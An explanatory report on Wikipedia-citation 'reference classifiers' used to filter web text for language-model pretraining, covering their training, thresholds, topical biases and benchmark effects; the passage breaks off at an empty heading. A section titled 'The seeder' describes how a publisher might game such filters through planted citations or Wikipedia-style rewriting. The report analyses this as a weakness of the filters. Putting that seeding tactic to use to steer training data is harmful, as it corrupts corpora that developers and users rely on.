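# Wikipedia citations as a mark of quality in filtering web text for language models

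## Why web text is filtered and how Wikipedia became a yardstick

A reference classifier is a program that scores a web page by how closely its text resembles the pages that Wikipedia articles cite. Several developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have used one to choose which web pages a model learns from. The best-known case is Meta's LLaMA family of models. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (*LLaMA*, 2023) trained a classifier to distinguish pages cited by Wikipedia from random web pages, and discarded every page that it did not classify as similar to the cited ones.

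A language model first learns by predicting the next word in a very large body of text called its pretraining corpus. LLaMA's corpus contained about 1.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and two thirds of the text used to train it came from a single public source, Common Crawl.

### What Common Crawl contains

Common Crawl is a nonprofit that has copied more than 10 petabytes of web pages since 2008 and gives the copies away. It publishes a new crawl about once a month. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) describes a typical crawl, which captured 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts in two weeks and included 0.7 billion addresses new to the archive. According to a Mozilla Foundation count that Common Crawl quotes, at least 64% of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023 used filtered versions of this material.

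The archive is an uneven sample of the web. *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* (Baack, 2024) draws on interviews with the organisation's director and its main crawl engineer. The crawler ranks each domain by harmonic centrality, which is higher when fewer links separate the domain from all the others, and takes more pages from high-ranking domains. Most of the text is English. Apart from fighting spam, the staff do not curate what the crawler collects, and they leave sorting the pages to whoever downloads them. The director's reason was that researchers who want to measure hate speech in a country need the archive to include it.

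The archive needs a lot of sorting before it can be used to train a model. Much of a web page is menus, cookie notices, error messages and contact details, and the same boilerplate repeats across pages. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024), which describes a three-trillion-token open corpus, gives figures for 25 crawls. Keeping only English pages removed 61.7% of the data. Deleting repeated paragraphs then removed about 70% of the paragraphs, mostly headers and navigation. Together the two steps cut 175.1 terabytes to 27.7, before any filtering for quality.

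In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) found that raw or lightly filtered Common Crawl text tended to be worse than more carefully assembled collections. They filtered 45 terabytes of compressed text down to 570 gigabytes, a little over 1%.

A quality filter is any rule or model that decides which crawled pages stay in a corpus. Some are very simple, such as a rule that drops every paragraph that does not end in a punctuation mark. Soldaini and colleagues object to the term because readers will take "quality" to mean that a text is informative or thorough, while the filters select by criteria that reflect somebody's values. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) defines quality as a classifier's prediction of how useful a page will be for pretraining, which is itself only a proxy for how well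 the finished model does on tests.

### How a classifier learns from examples

A rule about punctuation can catch a navigation menu, but nobody has written a rule that identifies good writing. Developers instead give a program two sets of example pages and let it find the differences. The positive examples are pages the developers consider good, and the negative examples are ordinary pages, usually drawn at random from the crawl. Nobody has judged the negative examples to be bad, and some are surely excellent.

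The sets need not be large by the standards of the web. *GneissWeb* (2025), which describes a corpus from IBM, reports training a filter on 400,000 documents, half of them positive and half negative. That filter uses fastText, a fast text classifier that turns up throughout this field. *Language-agnostic Topic Classification for Wikipedia* (2021) sets out the steps. fastText learns a list of numbers (a vector) for each word in its vocabulary, averages the vectors of all the words in a document, and applies logistic regression to the average. With two classes, the score comes to

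score = σ(b + w · (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ)/n)

where v₁ to vₙ are the vectors of the document's n words, w and b are learned weights, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. During training the program adjusts all these numbers, a little at a time, so that positives score closer to 1 and negatives closer to 0.

Each word in the formula contributes a fixed amount, w · v, which can be positive or negative, and the document's score depends only on the average of these amounts. In this basic form, the score doesn't depend on word order or on whether the text is true.

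Once the classifier is trained, the developer uses it to score every page in the crawl and discards pages that score below a chosen threshold. Developers often choose this threshold for practical reasons. Baack notes that the developers of Pile-CC, a filtered version of Common Crawl, set theirs to get a corpus of the size they needed.

A classifier learns whatever separates the two sets, whether or not the developer intended it. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) trained fastText with question-and-answer text as the positives and general web text as the negatives, then examined the documents with the most extreme scores. The paper suggests that the classifier may have learned to treat the format of a news article as a sign of low quality because news articles are not written as questions and answers.

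The choice of positives therefore largely determines which pages a filter keeps. *DataComp-LM* (2024), a project that compared ways of building training sets, focused its fastText experiments on this choice, trying Wikipedia, a mix of Wikipedia with books and Reddit-linked pages, and popular answers from a Reddit forum, among others. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) isolated the effect by building four classifiers with the same design and negatives but different positives. One learned from Wikipedia's articles and another from the pages those articles cite, and people easily confuse these two filters.

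### Three filters that involve Wikipedia

The oldest of the three is not a classifier. Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues (2019), in *CCNet*, took the text of Wikipedia in each of 48 languages and trained a small language model on it, a "5-gram" model that predicts each word or word piece from the four before it. They then measured how badly that model predicts a given web page. The measure is called perplexity:

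perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σ log pᵢ)

Here N is the number of word pieces on the page and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th piece. A page that reads like a Wikipedia article has low perplexity. The method scores pages only by their distance from Wikipedia's prose and uses no negative examples.

CCNet sorts the pages of each language into equal thirds called head, middle and tail. Journalism and other well-written text mostly landed in the head. The tail held keyword lists, but also valid writing whose vocabulary is far from an encyclopedia's, such as chatty blog comments and specialist forums full of jargon. Wenzek and colleagues found that word vectors trained on the English head scored 77.9% on a standard test of analogies, compared with 62.0% for those trained on the tail. They still kept all three groups, because they thought some of the tail could be useful for particular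 purposes. Later projects were more willing to discard pages. *Gaperon* (2025), which describes a set of French and English models, reports using the head, middle and tail labels together with a newer quality classifier to select its French web text and discarding the pages that fell short.

GPT-3's filter is a classifier, with Wikipedia articles among its positive examples. Brown and colleagues combined them with a collection of books and with WebText, a set of pages that Reddit users had linked to, and used unfiltered Common Crawl as the negatives. They selected pages partly at random instead of using a hard threshold. For each page, their program draws a random number from a Pareto distribution, in which most draws are small and a few are large, and keeps the page if the number exceeds one minus the page's score. With the setting they chose (α = 9), a page with score s has a 1/(2 − s)⁹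 chance of being kept. That chance is 100% for a score of 1, 42% for 0.9, under 3% for 0.5, and 1 in 512 for zero. Brown and colleagues chose this method so that the corpus would keep a few documents unlike anything in their reference collections.

The third filter is the reference classifier, the subject of this report. Its positive examples are the outside pages that Wikipedia articles link to as sources, not the text of Wikipedia itself. Wikipedia articles often cite newspaper match reports, museum press releases and pages of census results, which do not read like encyclopedia entries. A page written in encyclopedic prose might do very well under CCNet's measure and less well under this one.

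Part of the confusion probably arises because developers have used the two together. Touvron and colleagues ran the CCNet pipeline first and then their reference classifier. Weber, Fu and colleagues (2024) did the same in two separate steps for *RedPajama*, an open reconstruction of LLaMA's training data. "Filtered for similarity to Wikipedia" could describe either step, but a page can pass one and fail the other.

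### Borrowing the judgement of volunteers

The idea of using people's links to label good text came from Reddit, a discussion site where users post links and vote them up or down. WebText was built from those links, and the GPT-3 paper thanks the users who upvoted them. OpenWebText2, the open successor to WebText, contains the text of every page that Reddit users had shared and upvoted at least three times up to April 2020. Pile-CC's makers then trained their own classifier with OpenWebText2 as the positive examples, the same method used for the reference classifier but with links from a different group of people.

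Criticism has focused on the crowd doing the voting. Baack points out that Reddit's users are a fairly uniform group, that some of its communities are toxic, and that pages those communities upvoted have very likely ended up in the reference sets. An upvote may also mean only that a page was funny. A Wikipedia citation is, on its face, a better signal because it is supposed to support a statement in an article, under sourcing rules that other volunteers can enforce.

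Wikipedia's external links are also free and plentiful. *On the Value of Wikipedia as a Gateway to the Web* (2021) counts 63.1 million in English Wikipedia. That total overstates the number of citations because it includes other links, such as about 506,000 to the official websites of the people, companies and places the articles describe. But it gives the scale of what volunteers have already picked out, on every topic that has an article. A developer can download a snapshot, a dated copy of all the articles, and extract the links. Paying people to choose good pages would produce far fewer, and the developer would have to decide which subjects to cover.

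### The seeder

Because anyone can edit Wikipedia, a seeder, meaning someone who publishes web text to influence models later trained on it, could try to exploit its use as a yardstick. The motive can be commercial. Common Crawl tells businesses on its blog that being present in AI training data now matters as much as search rankings once did. There is evidence that style alone can change a filter's decision. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) reports that reformatting documents to look like Wikipedia made FineWeb-Edu, a filter meant to pick out educational text, reverse its decision on about 7% of them and let in pages it had been keeping out. FineWeb-Edu is not a reference classifier and the test involved no citations, but the result shows why a seeder would be interested in what filters select for.

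Suppose a firm that sells lime putty publishes a guide to repairing old brick walls. The guide has a recognisable style, with short numbered steps, frequent use of "you", and a mention of the firm's product in every other paragraph. The owner has two hundred more pages in the same style and would like all of them in the next generation of training corpora. Someone then cites the guide in Wikipedia's article on mortar as the source for a sentence about drying times.

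In June a developer downloads a snapshot of Wikipedia, extracts the cited addresses, fetches some of the pages and trains a reference classifier on them. The citation to the lime guide affects the classifier only if the guide is in that sample, and even then the guide is one positive example among a great many.

The developer next scores the pages in a few Common Crawl archives. The guide can enter the corpus by this route only if Common Crawl's crawler happened to fetch it, and its score depends only on its words, not on whether Wikipedia cites it. The guide might therefore be cited and still score below the threshold, while a rival's guide that no Wikipedia editor has ever seen scores above it. A citation doesn't guarantee that a page resembles other cited pages or that it will be admitted to the corpus.

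The owner hopes that the single citation will train the classifier to score the firm's style highly, so that the other two hundred pages pass as well. For that to happen, the link has to stay on Wikipedia until the date of the snapshot, and the developer has to draw the guide into the training sample. That one example then has to shift the learned weights enough to move other pages over the threshold, and those pages have to pass every other filter in the pipeline. The developer also has to be using a reference classifier, which can no longer be assumed. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* applied ten classifiers in October 2026, and none of them was a reference classifier.

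## How a classifier is trained on the pages Wikipedia cites

The reference classifier with the fullest public documentation is a reconstruction of LLaMA's. Touvron and colleagues described the original in a single sentence, as a linear model, and did not give the number of training examples, the language edition of Wikipedia, or the score a page needed to pass.

Weber and colleagues had to make these choices themselves when they began rebuilding LLaMA's training data as an open corpus, RedPajama-V1, in the spring of 2023. They published a list of the questions the LLaMA paper left open, with their answer to each. RedPajama-V1 is the best available guide to the procedure, though nobody outside Meta can check how closely it matches the original.

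### Collecting the pages

Weber and colleagues extracted 38 million web addresses from the latest snapshot of English Wikipedia available by April 1, 2023. They downloaded 300,000 pages from these addresses and used them as positive examples for the classifier.

They don't explain how they picked the 300,000. If they drew addresses at random, the sites that Wikipedia cites most often supplied the most examples. If they worked through the addresses in order, the sample would lean towards Wikipedia's oldest articles, because a snapshot lists articles roughly in the order editors created them. A random draw seems more likely, since it is easy and the usual practice.

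Most outside links in a Wikipedia article are either in footnotes, which support particular statements, or in a list near the end headed "External links", which points readers to related pages such as the subject's official website. Weber and colleagues call their pages "Wikipedia references" but do not say whether they left out these lists. A program that collects every web address would pick up both kinds of link, and a company's home page could then become a positive example without supporting any statement in the article.

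The 2021 count mentioned earlier found 63.1 million external links in English Wikipedia. The project's 38 million addresses could be only those in footnotes, or all the external links with duplicates removed, since many articles link to the same page.

The project fetched these pages itself, so a page could be a training example even if Common Crawl had never captured it. The classifier learned from whatever each address returned in 2023, which may differ from what the Wikipedia editor had read, for example if the owner had since rewritten the page.

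### Cleaning the text

The next step was to run the downloaded pages through CCNet, the same software that processed the Common Crawl pages to be filtered. Weber and colleagues describe this as a moderate cleaning.

Without this step, the classifier could learn to separate the two sets of examples by their leftover boilerplate. For example, if the cited pages still carried cookie notices and the ordinary pages did not, the word "cookies" would become a sign of quality, and the filter would favour pages with badly extracted text.

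*DataComp-LM* took a similar precaution when training a classifier on Wikipedia's own articles. It deleted the headings "See Also" and "References", at least one of which occurs in 90% of articles, so that the classifier would have to rely on the content. The paper also suggests that its text extraction tool may have helped, because it aggressively removed the boilerplate that repeats across a site's pages.

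Weber and colleagues don't name the source of the negative examples in RedPajama-V1. LLaMA's were randomly sampled pages, and they presumably used something similar. They say the fastText classifiers in their later corpus, RedPajama-V2, were trained against unfiltered text from that corpus. That can't be literally true of the reference classifier, because they had already built it for the first corpus and reused it in the second.

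The number of negatives is also unclear. The published list of decisions mentions "300k training samples", which is the same as the number of pages downloaded. This figure could refer to the positives alone or to the positives and negatives together.

### Turning words into a score

Weber and colleagues trained a fastText classifier with unigram features, meaning that it uses single words and ignores pairs and phrases. This is the basic form of fastText introduced earlier. If z stands for b plus the average of the words' contributions, the function σ turns it into a score as follows:

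score = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Take an invented five-word text from the lime firm's guide, "Mix your lime putty slowly". Real word vectors usually have a hundred or more numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Let w = (2, −1) and b = 0, and suppose that training has produced these vectors:

| Word | Vector | Contribution (w · v) |
|---|---|---|
| mix | (−0.6, 0.8) | −2.0 |
| your | (−1.0, 1.5) | −3.5 |
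| lime | (0.5, −0.5) | 1.5 |
| putty | (0.0, 0.5) | −0.5 |
| slowly | (−0.5, 0.5) | −1.5 |
| **Average** | **(−0.32, 0.56)** | **−1.2** |

With z = −1.2, the score is 1/(1 + e^1.2), or about 0.23. RedPajama's rule removes pages that score less than 0.25, so it would remove this text.

If "the" replaces "your" and has the vector (0.1, −0.1), it contributes 0.3. The average contribution rises to −0.44 and the score to 0.39, so the filter keeps the text. The instruction to the reader is the same, but the score is higher because "your" had a strongly negative contribution in this toy classifier, as it might if ordinary web pages addressed the reader more often than cited pages do.

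A swap has such a large effect only because the text is short. In a page of 1,000 words, the same swap would move the average by 0.0038 instead of 0.76.

During training, the program scores one example at a time and corrects its numbers in proportion to its error:

w ← w + η(y − s)v̄

Here v̄ is the average of the page's word vectors, s is the page's score, y is 1 for a cited page and 0 for an ordinary one, and η is a small step size. The program also adds η(y − s)w/n to the vector of every word on the page, where n is the number of words. The correction shrinks toward zero as s approaches y.

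Training on a cited page raises the contributions of the words it contains, and training on an ordinary page lowers them. A word that is equally common in both sets therefore usually ends up with little influence. Words that are more frequent in one set accumulate a positive or negative contribution, and these contributions are all the classifier learns about what makes a page worth citing.

### Choosing the threshold

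Weber and colleagues took five crawls, one per year from 2019 to 2023, and threw away the pages in CCNet's tail. They then removed every remaining page that the reference classifier scored below 0.25.

RedPajama-V1's developers chose a threshold of 0.25 because it reduced their Common Crawl text to about the size of LLaMA's. RedPajama-V1 has 878 billion tokens from Common Crawl, and LLaMA had roughly 850 billion distinct tokens from it. The LLaMA figure is calculated from Touvron and colleagues' report that Common Crawl made up 67% of the 1.4 trillion training tokens and that the model was trained on it for 1.1 epochs. The threshold therefore reflects a target size rather than a judgement about where good writing begins, and it would have been higher with larger crawls and the same target.

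A cut-off of 0.25 seems lenient because, in the formula above, it admits any page whose z is at least −1.10, including many that the classifier rates as more likely to be ordinary than cited. Lucy and colleagues, who catalogued the filters behind several well-known models, list LLaMA's decision as binary, which would normally mean a cut-off of 0.5.

However, the two numbers aren't directly comparable, because a classifier's scores depend on the mix of examples it was trained on. A page that scores 0.5 with a classifier trained on equal numbers of cited and ordinary pages would score about 0.25 if the training set had three ordinary pages for every cited one. The number of ordinary pages used to train RedPajama-V1's classifier is unknown, so we can't tell how strict its threshold is.

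Both corpora also include web pages that the reference classifier didn't screen. Another 15% of LLaMA's training text came from C4, an older filtered version of Common Crawl whose quality rules mostly check features such as punctuation and word count. RedPajama-V1 has 175 billion tokens from C4. A page that failed the classifier could still be in either corpus if it was in C4.

### Nobody looks up the citation

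The list of cited addresses is not used after training. The classifier doesn't store the addresses of its positive examples, so it can't recognise a cited page by its address.

*RedPajama-Data-v2* (2023), in which the company Together AI announced its second RedPajama corpus, includes a short sample function that reproduces the first corpus's filtering rule. The function checks only a page's stored score and rejects the page if the score is below 0.25. It does not take the page's address as an input.

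None of the reference classifiers described here automatically admits a page because Wikipedia cites it, although a developer with a list of 38 million cited addresses could easily build a filter that did. The classifiers score a cited page in the same way as any other page. A cited page may have a small advantage if it was one of the training examples, because training on it raised the scores of the words it contains, but other positive examples with the same words raised those scores too.

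### Who has used it

Five releases have a documented connection to this kind of classifier. Their descriptions vary a lot in detail:

| Release | Positive examples | Negative examples | Treatment of low-scoring pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA (2023) | Pages used as references in Wikipedia | Randomly sampled pages | Discarded |
| RedPajama-V1 (2023) | 300,000 pages linked from English Wikipedia | Not stated | Discarded below 0.25 |
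| RedPajama-V2 (2023) | Same classifier as RedPajama-V1 | Same classifier as RedPajama-V1 | Kept, with the score attached |
| Llama 3 (2024) | Texts referenced by Wikipedia | Not stated | Not stated |
| Dolma 1.7 (2024) | Seven sources, including pages cited by Wikipedia | Random Common Crawl pages, adult sites and fake news sites | Discarded, threshold not stated |

Together AI included the reference classifier's scores in RedPajama-V2 but, unusually, didn't use them to remove any documents. The corpus covers five languages and draws on 84 crawls from 2014 to 2023. The scores are among more than 40 quality measures that Together AI attached to its documents so that other developers could do their own filtering. The classifier's scores exist only for English pages that CCNet had placed in its top two groups. According to Weber and colleagues, those groups contain 24.5 billion English documents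 before duplicates are removed.

Anyone who downloads the corpus can apply the 0.25 rule, choose another threshold, or ignore the score. Weber and colleagues tried combining it with rules on word count, line length and resemblance to Wikipedia's prose when they trained small test models.

The scores in RedPajama-V2 come from the classifier built for RedPajama-V1. A page crawled in 2014 therefore has a score based on what Wikipedia cited in the spring of 2023, and citations added later don't affect any score in the corpus.

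Some developers who built on the RedPajama corpora relied on the filter's decisions instead of running their own classifier. SlimPajama, for example, is a cleaned and deduplicated version of RedPajama-V1, so its Common Crawl text contains only pages that had passed the 0.25 threshold.

Weber and colleagues list OLMo, a family of open models from the research institute Ai2, among the models trained on RedPajama. But the dataset card for Dolma, OLMo's training corpus, shows that version 1.7 took only two portions of RedPajama-V1, neither of which had gone through the reference classifier: scientific papers from arXiv, and questions and answers from Stack Exchange.

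Meta returned to the idea for Llama 3, whose pretraining corpus of about 15 trillion tokens was roughly ten times the size of LLaMA's. The section on filtering in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes experiments with several quality classifiers, including a fastText model trained to recognise whether Wikipedia would reference a given text. It cites the original LLaMA paper there, which suggests that LLaMA's unnamed linear model was also built with fastText, as Weber and colleagues had guessed.

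In the other approach described in the same passage, the team gave Llama 2, their previous chat model, a written set of quality requirements and asked it to judge whether web documents met them. They then trained a smaller model, which needed less compute, to predict scores for the rest of the web. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* mentions an experimental comparison of filtering set-ups but does not identify the one that produced the final corpus. The reference classifier may therefore have removed many pages from Llama 3's training data, or none.

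Dolma 1.7, the fifth case, only partly fits the definition of a reference classifier. Ai2's *OLMo 1.7–7B* (2024), the blog post that introduced the corpus, describes a fastText filter whose positive examples came from seven sources: pages cited in Wikipedia, Wikipedia itself, posts from small independent websites, the OpenHermes 2.5 collection of instructions and answers, academic papers, out-of-copyright books from Project Gutenberg, and mathematical web pages. The negatives also differed from LLaMA's, as Ai2 added pages from adult and fake news sites to a random sample of Common Crawl.

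A page could score high on this filter because it resembles a cited newspaper report, a physics paper or a Victorian novel. The two sets of examples came to about 25 gigabytes of text, but Ai2 does not say how much of it was cited pages. Ai2 has also published the trained filter, as *dolma-1_7-fasttext-quality-filter*, but its documentation file is empty, so the blog post remains the main account of how it works.

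Lucy and colleagues made another reconstruction but did not use it to produce a training corpus. It was a reference classifier, one of four classifiers they compared, and they adapted it from an existing copy of GPT-3's quality filter. It uses logistic regression and was trained on about 300 million tokens per class, with negatives from the September 2019 Common Crawl archive.

This version matters because it comes with a detailed analysis of the kinds of text it scores highly, which the filters that developers actually used lack. But its training data and probably its features differ from RedPajama's, so the two could score individual pages differently even if they share the same broad tendencies.

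### Cited pages as training text

Dolma 1.7 also included cited pages directly in its corpus. They came from MegaWika, a Johns Hopkins University dataset that pairs passages of Wikipedia articles with the text of the web pages they cite, so Ai2 did not have to extract the addresses and download the pages itself.

Soldaini and colleagues' dataset card for Dolma lists 3.2 million MegaWika documents (4.6 billion tokens) and describes them as English web pages cited from Wikipedia. The MegaWika collection has a cut-off date of July 2023. Ai2 used all of it but sampled only half of the text in Dolma's own selection from Common Crawl.

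A Wikipedia citation did help get these pages into a pretraining corpus, whether or not Common Crawl had captured them, but it didn't guarantee their inclusion. The citation first had to be included in MegaWika. According to the card, Ai2 then processed the documents with the full Dolma pipeline, which includes steps for removing unsuitable and duplicate text.

The benefit was also limited to the cited page. Including the lime firm's guide in this way would not help the firm's other two hundred pages. They could gain only from the fastText filter, if training on MegaWika's text had raised their scores.

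MegaWika makes up less than 0.3% of the roughly 1.7 trillion tokens in Dolma 1.7 after sampling. Wikipedia's own articles and Wikibooks together have 3.7 billion tokens before sampling, fewer than MegaWika, but Ai2 included them twice.

Ai2 trained OLMo 1.7 in two stages. In the second, it trained the model on 50 billion tokens from what it called a high-quality subset of Dolma. Ai2 left MegaWika's cited pages, Common Crawl text and news articles out of this subset but kept everything from Wikipedia. Ai2's post doesn't include a reason. The institute thus used cited pages to define high quality for its filter but excluded them from its own selection of high-quality text.

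### After 2024

There is no documented case from 2025 or 2026 of a developer training a new reference classifier or using one to filter a new pretraining corpus. The closest recent example is *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025), which describes the training data for an Arabic language model. The model's developers trained three fastText classifiers on combinations of datasets that included Wikipedia's own articles, not the pages those articles cite. They also had a language model grade 100,000 web pages for educational value and trained another classifier on the grades, an approach now common in newer pipelines.

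This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because many developers of large models publish little or nothing about their filters, and one that still used a reference classifier would have no particular reason to announce it. The scores in RedPajama-V2 also remain publicly available. A developer who used them today would be selecting pages with a classifier trained on Wikipedia's links as of spring 2023.

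## What the classifier treats as quality, and whether it helps

Lucy and colleagues ran their reconstruction of a reference classifier on many websites to see which pages it favoured.

### The websites it keeps and discards

The researchers collected 10.3 million websites from 24 Common Crawl archives from 2020 to 2023. Every site had an "about" page where its owners described themselves. A clustering program sorted the sites into 50 topics by the words on these pages and labelled each topic with its most typical words, such as "news, media" or "blog, like". The researchers then picked one other page at random from each site and scored it with ten filters. Five compared the page with a reference collection, one applied simple rules, and four checked whether the text was English.

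Lucy and colleagues tested each filter twice on the full set of pages, first keeping only the highest-scoring tenth and then discarding only the lowest-scoring tenth. A filter whose scores didn't depend on topic would keep 10% of every topic in the first test and discard 10% in the second.

In the first test, the reference classifier kept 28% of news and media pages, raising their share of the collection from 1.4% to 4.0%. The table compares its results with those of the researchers' classifier trained on Wikipedia's own articles.

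| Topic | Kept by the reference classifier | Kept by the classifier trained on Wikipedia's articles |
|---|---|---|
| News, media | 28% | 17% |
| Club, members | 23% | 17% |
| Music, band | 23% | 21% |
| Film, production | 23% | 25% |
| Research, university | 22% | 26% |
| Community, local | 20% | 14% |
| Writing, books | 18% | 15% |
| Students, school | 16% | 14% |

The two classifiers differ most on news. Wikipedia articles cite newspapers heavily but aren't written like them, so a classifier trained on the cited sources scores news much higher than one trained on the articles. A third classifier, trained on pages that Reddit users had linked to, kept even more of the news pages (32%).

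In the second test, the reference classifier discarded 21% of blog pages, 20% of pages from furniture and jewellery sites, 19% each for homes and women's fashion, 18% for cleaning and repair services, and 15% for online shops. Most of these sites sell something. The lime firm's website would probably fall under "home, homes" or "products, quality", and the classifier discarded 14% of pages in the latter.

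Blogs are the more surprising case, because other filters rated them more favorably. The classifier trained on Reddit links discarded 16% of blog pages but also placed 18% in its top tenth. Blogs were not among the ten topics that the classifier trained on Wikipedia's articles discarded most. The reference classifier probably scores blogs so low because Wikipedia's editors seldom cite personal blogs.

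These figures are averages, and a page's topic doesn't determine whether it passes. Most news pages failed the first test, and most blog pages passed the second.

The first test is probably closer to how developers have used these classifiers. The top tenth began at a score of 0.38 and the bottom tenth ended at 0.002, so most pages scored very low. On this scale, RedPajama's threshold of 0.25 would keep somewhat more than a tenth of the pages, and 0.5 would keep less than a tenth. The comparison is rough because the two classifiers had different training data, and because Lucy and colleagues tested each filter by itself, whereas RedPajama-V1's developers had already removed the pages in CCNet's tail.

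### Whose pages they are

About a quarter of the sites belonged to individuals. A language model identified the roles people gave themselves on their "about" pages, such as "teacher" or "mother". In the first test, the reference classifier kept 32% of pages from correspondents' sites and about 30% from those of mayors, historians, bandleaders and sopranos. In the second, it discarded 25% of pages from quilters' sites, 24% from those of crafters and home inspectors, and 19% from those of knitters and handymen.

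Pages associated with more prestigious occupations scored slightly higher. The correlation was 0.17, so prestige accounts for about 3% of the variation in scores between roles. The correlation with pay was smaller and not statistically significant.

Lucy and colleagues also checked how a page's score changed when it used more of the vocabulary typical of its owner's role. With most of the filters, using more of it tended to raise scores for roles that already did well, such as historian, but had no effect or lowered scores further for the lowest-scoring roles, such as quilter.

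The researchers had expected the filters to favour organisations, which can afford editors. Nearly all the filters favoured individuals instead, and the reference classifier was the exception. In the first test, it kept 11% of individuals' pages and 10% of organisations' pages. In the second, it discarded 11% and 10% respectively. Within topics, individuals scored significantly higher than organisations in only 32% of cases, compared with at least 60% for every other filter that produces a score. This fits with Wikipedia's reliance on institutional sources, although the study doesn't report how often organisations scored significantly higher.

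### Style and truth

The results so far don't separate the effects of subject and style. A quilter's page may score low because it is about quilts or because it is chatty. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) partly separated the two, but they studied a reconstruction of GPT-3's filter, whose positive examples were Wikipedia articles, books, and pages linked from Reddit. Their findings apply to a reference classifier only by analogy, though the analogy is fairly close, since Lucy and colleagues reused that study's code and negative examples, and news sites are the most common source of the Reddit-linked pages.

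Gururangan and colleagues scored 910,000 articles from the student newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. For 10,000 opinion pieces, they estimated how subject, length and choice of pronouns each affected the score, holding the others constant. Articles about the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than articles about food, and articles about sport scored 25 points higher. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points, while doubling an article's length raised it by 9. If a reference classifier behaves the same way, the lime guide's constant use of "you" lowers its score, but less than its subject does.

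Articles from schools in urban areas with more graduates and more expensive houses also scored higher. The individual effects were modest. Scores were one percentage point higher where house prices were twice as high, and about 7 points higher in a fully urban county than in a fully rural one. All the school and neighbourhood characteristics together explained 14% of the variation between schools.

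The researchers next compared the filter's scores with three human measures of quality. In a sample of about 17,600 news articles, those from outlets that fact-checkers rate as unreliable scored no differently from those from reliable outlets. Among 12,100 essays from an English proficiency exam, the correlation between the filter's score and the examiners' grade was only 0.12. The essay question mattered far more. Answers to one about advertising scored 67 points higher than answers to the baseline question. Among books that had won a Pulitzer Prize, poetry and drama scored lower than non-fiction and novels.

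The result on news is the most likely to hold for a reference classifier, because neither filter can detect whether a statement is true. It might not hold, however, because Wikipedia's editors try to avoid unreliable outlets. Those outlets should therefore be rarer among cited pages than among pages popular on Reddit, and a classifier could learn some of their characteristic vocabulary. Repeating the test with cited pages as positives would show whether the result holds.

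### Whether models improve

A filter that favors odd pages could still produce good training data. Weber and colleagues compared 19 differently prepared corpora by training small language models on them. Each model had 468 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and was trained on 100 billion tokens. The researchers averaged each model's scores on a set of standard tests and measured its perplexity on the Pile, an older collection of books, papers, program code and web pages. Lower perplexity means better predictions.

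These are the most relevant results. The Gopher rules are simple checks, such as limits on a page's length and on repetition.

| Corpus | Reference classifier? | Average test score | Perplexity on the Pile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl part of RedPajama-V1 | Yes | 35.6 | 18.7 |
| One 2023 crawl, unfiltered | No | 36.4 | 19.7 |
| Same crawl, near-duplicates removed, Gopher rules | No | 37.6 | 24.9 |
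| Nine crawls, near-duplicates removed, C4 and Gopher rules | No | 36.7 | 43.8 |
| Nine crawls, near-duplicates removed, custom rules | Yes | 35.8 | 18.5 |
| Nine crawls, near-duplicates removed, custom rules and Gopher's repetition rules | Yes | 35.9 | 19.8 |

RedPajama-V1's average was the second lowest of the 19, below that of the unfiltered corpus. But the first three rows differ in too many ways to show that the reference classifier made the data worse. RedPajama-V1 combines five crawls, and its developers removed duplicates only within separate pieces of each. The unfiltered corpus comes from a single crawl and still contains its duplicates. The corpus that scored 37.6 was filtered with the Gopher rules but also had near-duplicates removed more thoroughly, so its score can't be attributed to the rules alone.

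The nine-crawl corpora make a better comparison because they use the same crawls and remove duplicates the same way. Their averages run from 35.3 to 36.7, and the two that used the reference classifier are in the lower half of that range. However, their other rules also vary, and no two of the 19 corpora differ only in whether they used the reference classifier.

The gaps are also small. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects, the 19 models scored between 24.4% and 27.0%, where guessing would get 25%. The differences on MMLU are mostly noise, and they affect the averages.

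Some individual tests are more informative. On PIQA, which asks about everyday physical tasks, the three corpora that used the reference classifier had the three lowest scores of the 19 (57.3 to 59.6, compared with 61.1 or more for the others). They also came last on HellaSwag, which asks how a description of an ordinary activity continues. On SciQ, a set of science questions, all three were in the top five.

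Weber and colleagues also trained three larger models, with 1.6 billion parameters each, and the pattern was the same. The model that used the reference classifier scored lowest on HellaSwag and on PIQA, where it scored 67.4 and the other two scored 71.3 and 73.8. Its overall average of 50.0 was between theirs.

This looks a lot like the preferences that Lucy and colleagues found. A filter that discards the pages of crafters, handymen and household businesses leaves a model with less text about how people do practical things. That would explain why the losses are concentrated in these two tests, though Weber and colleagues don't make this connection and nobody has tested it directly.

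The low perplexity on the Pile is weaker evidence for the classifier than it appears, because the unfiltered crawl did almost as well. The very high perplexities among the nine-crawl corpora probably come from C4's rules, which delete lines that don't end in punctuation. The Pile contains many such lines, especially in its program code. Applying C4's rules to the single 2023 crawl, after removing near-duplicates, gave a perplexity of 36.3. RedPajama-V1 also had a low perplexity on a second collection, Paloma, but Paloma includes text from RedPajama-V1.

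*DataComp-LM* also trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on several corpora, using the same procedure for each, and scored them on 22 tests, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. RedPajama-V1's Common Crawl text scored 24.0, compared with 23.7 for C4 and 25.1 for RefinedWeb, which was filtered with simple rules and no quality classifier.

The difference between RedPajama-V1 and RefinedWeb may have nothing to do with filtering. RedPajama's developers used the plain text that Common Crawl supplies, which includes a lot of menus and notices. In a separate experiment, *DataComp-LM* found that replacing this text with a cleaner extraction raised the score from 20.7 to 24.1.

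### Comparing positive examples

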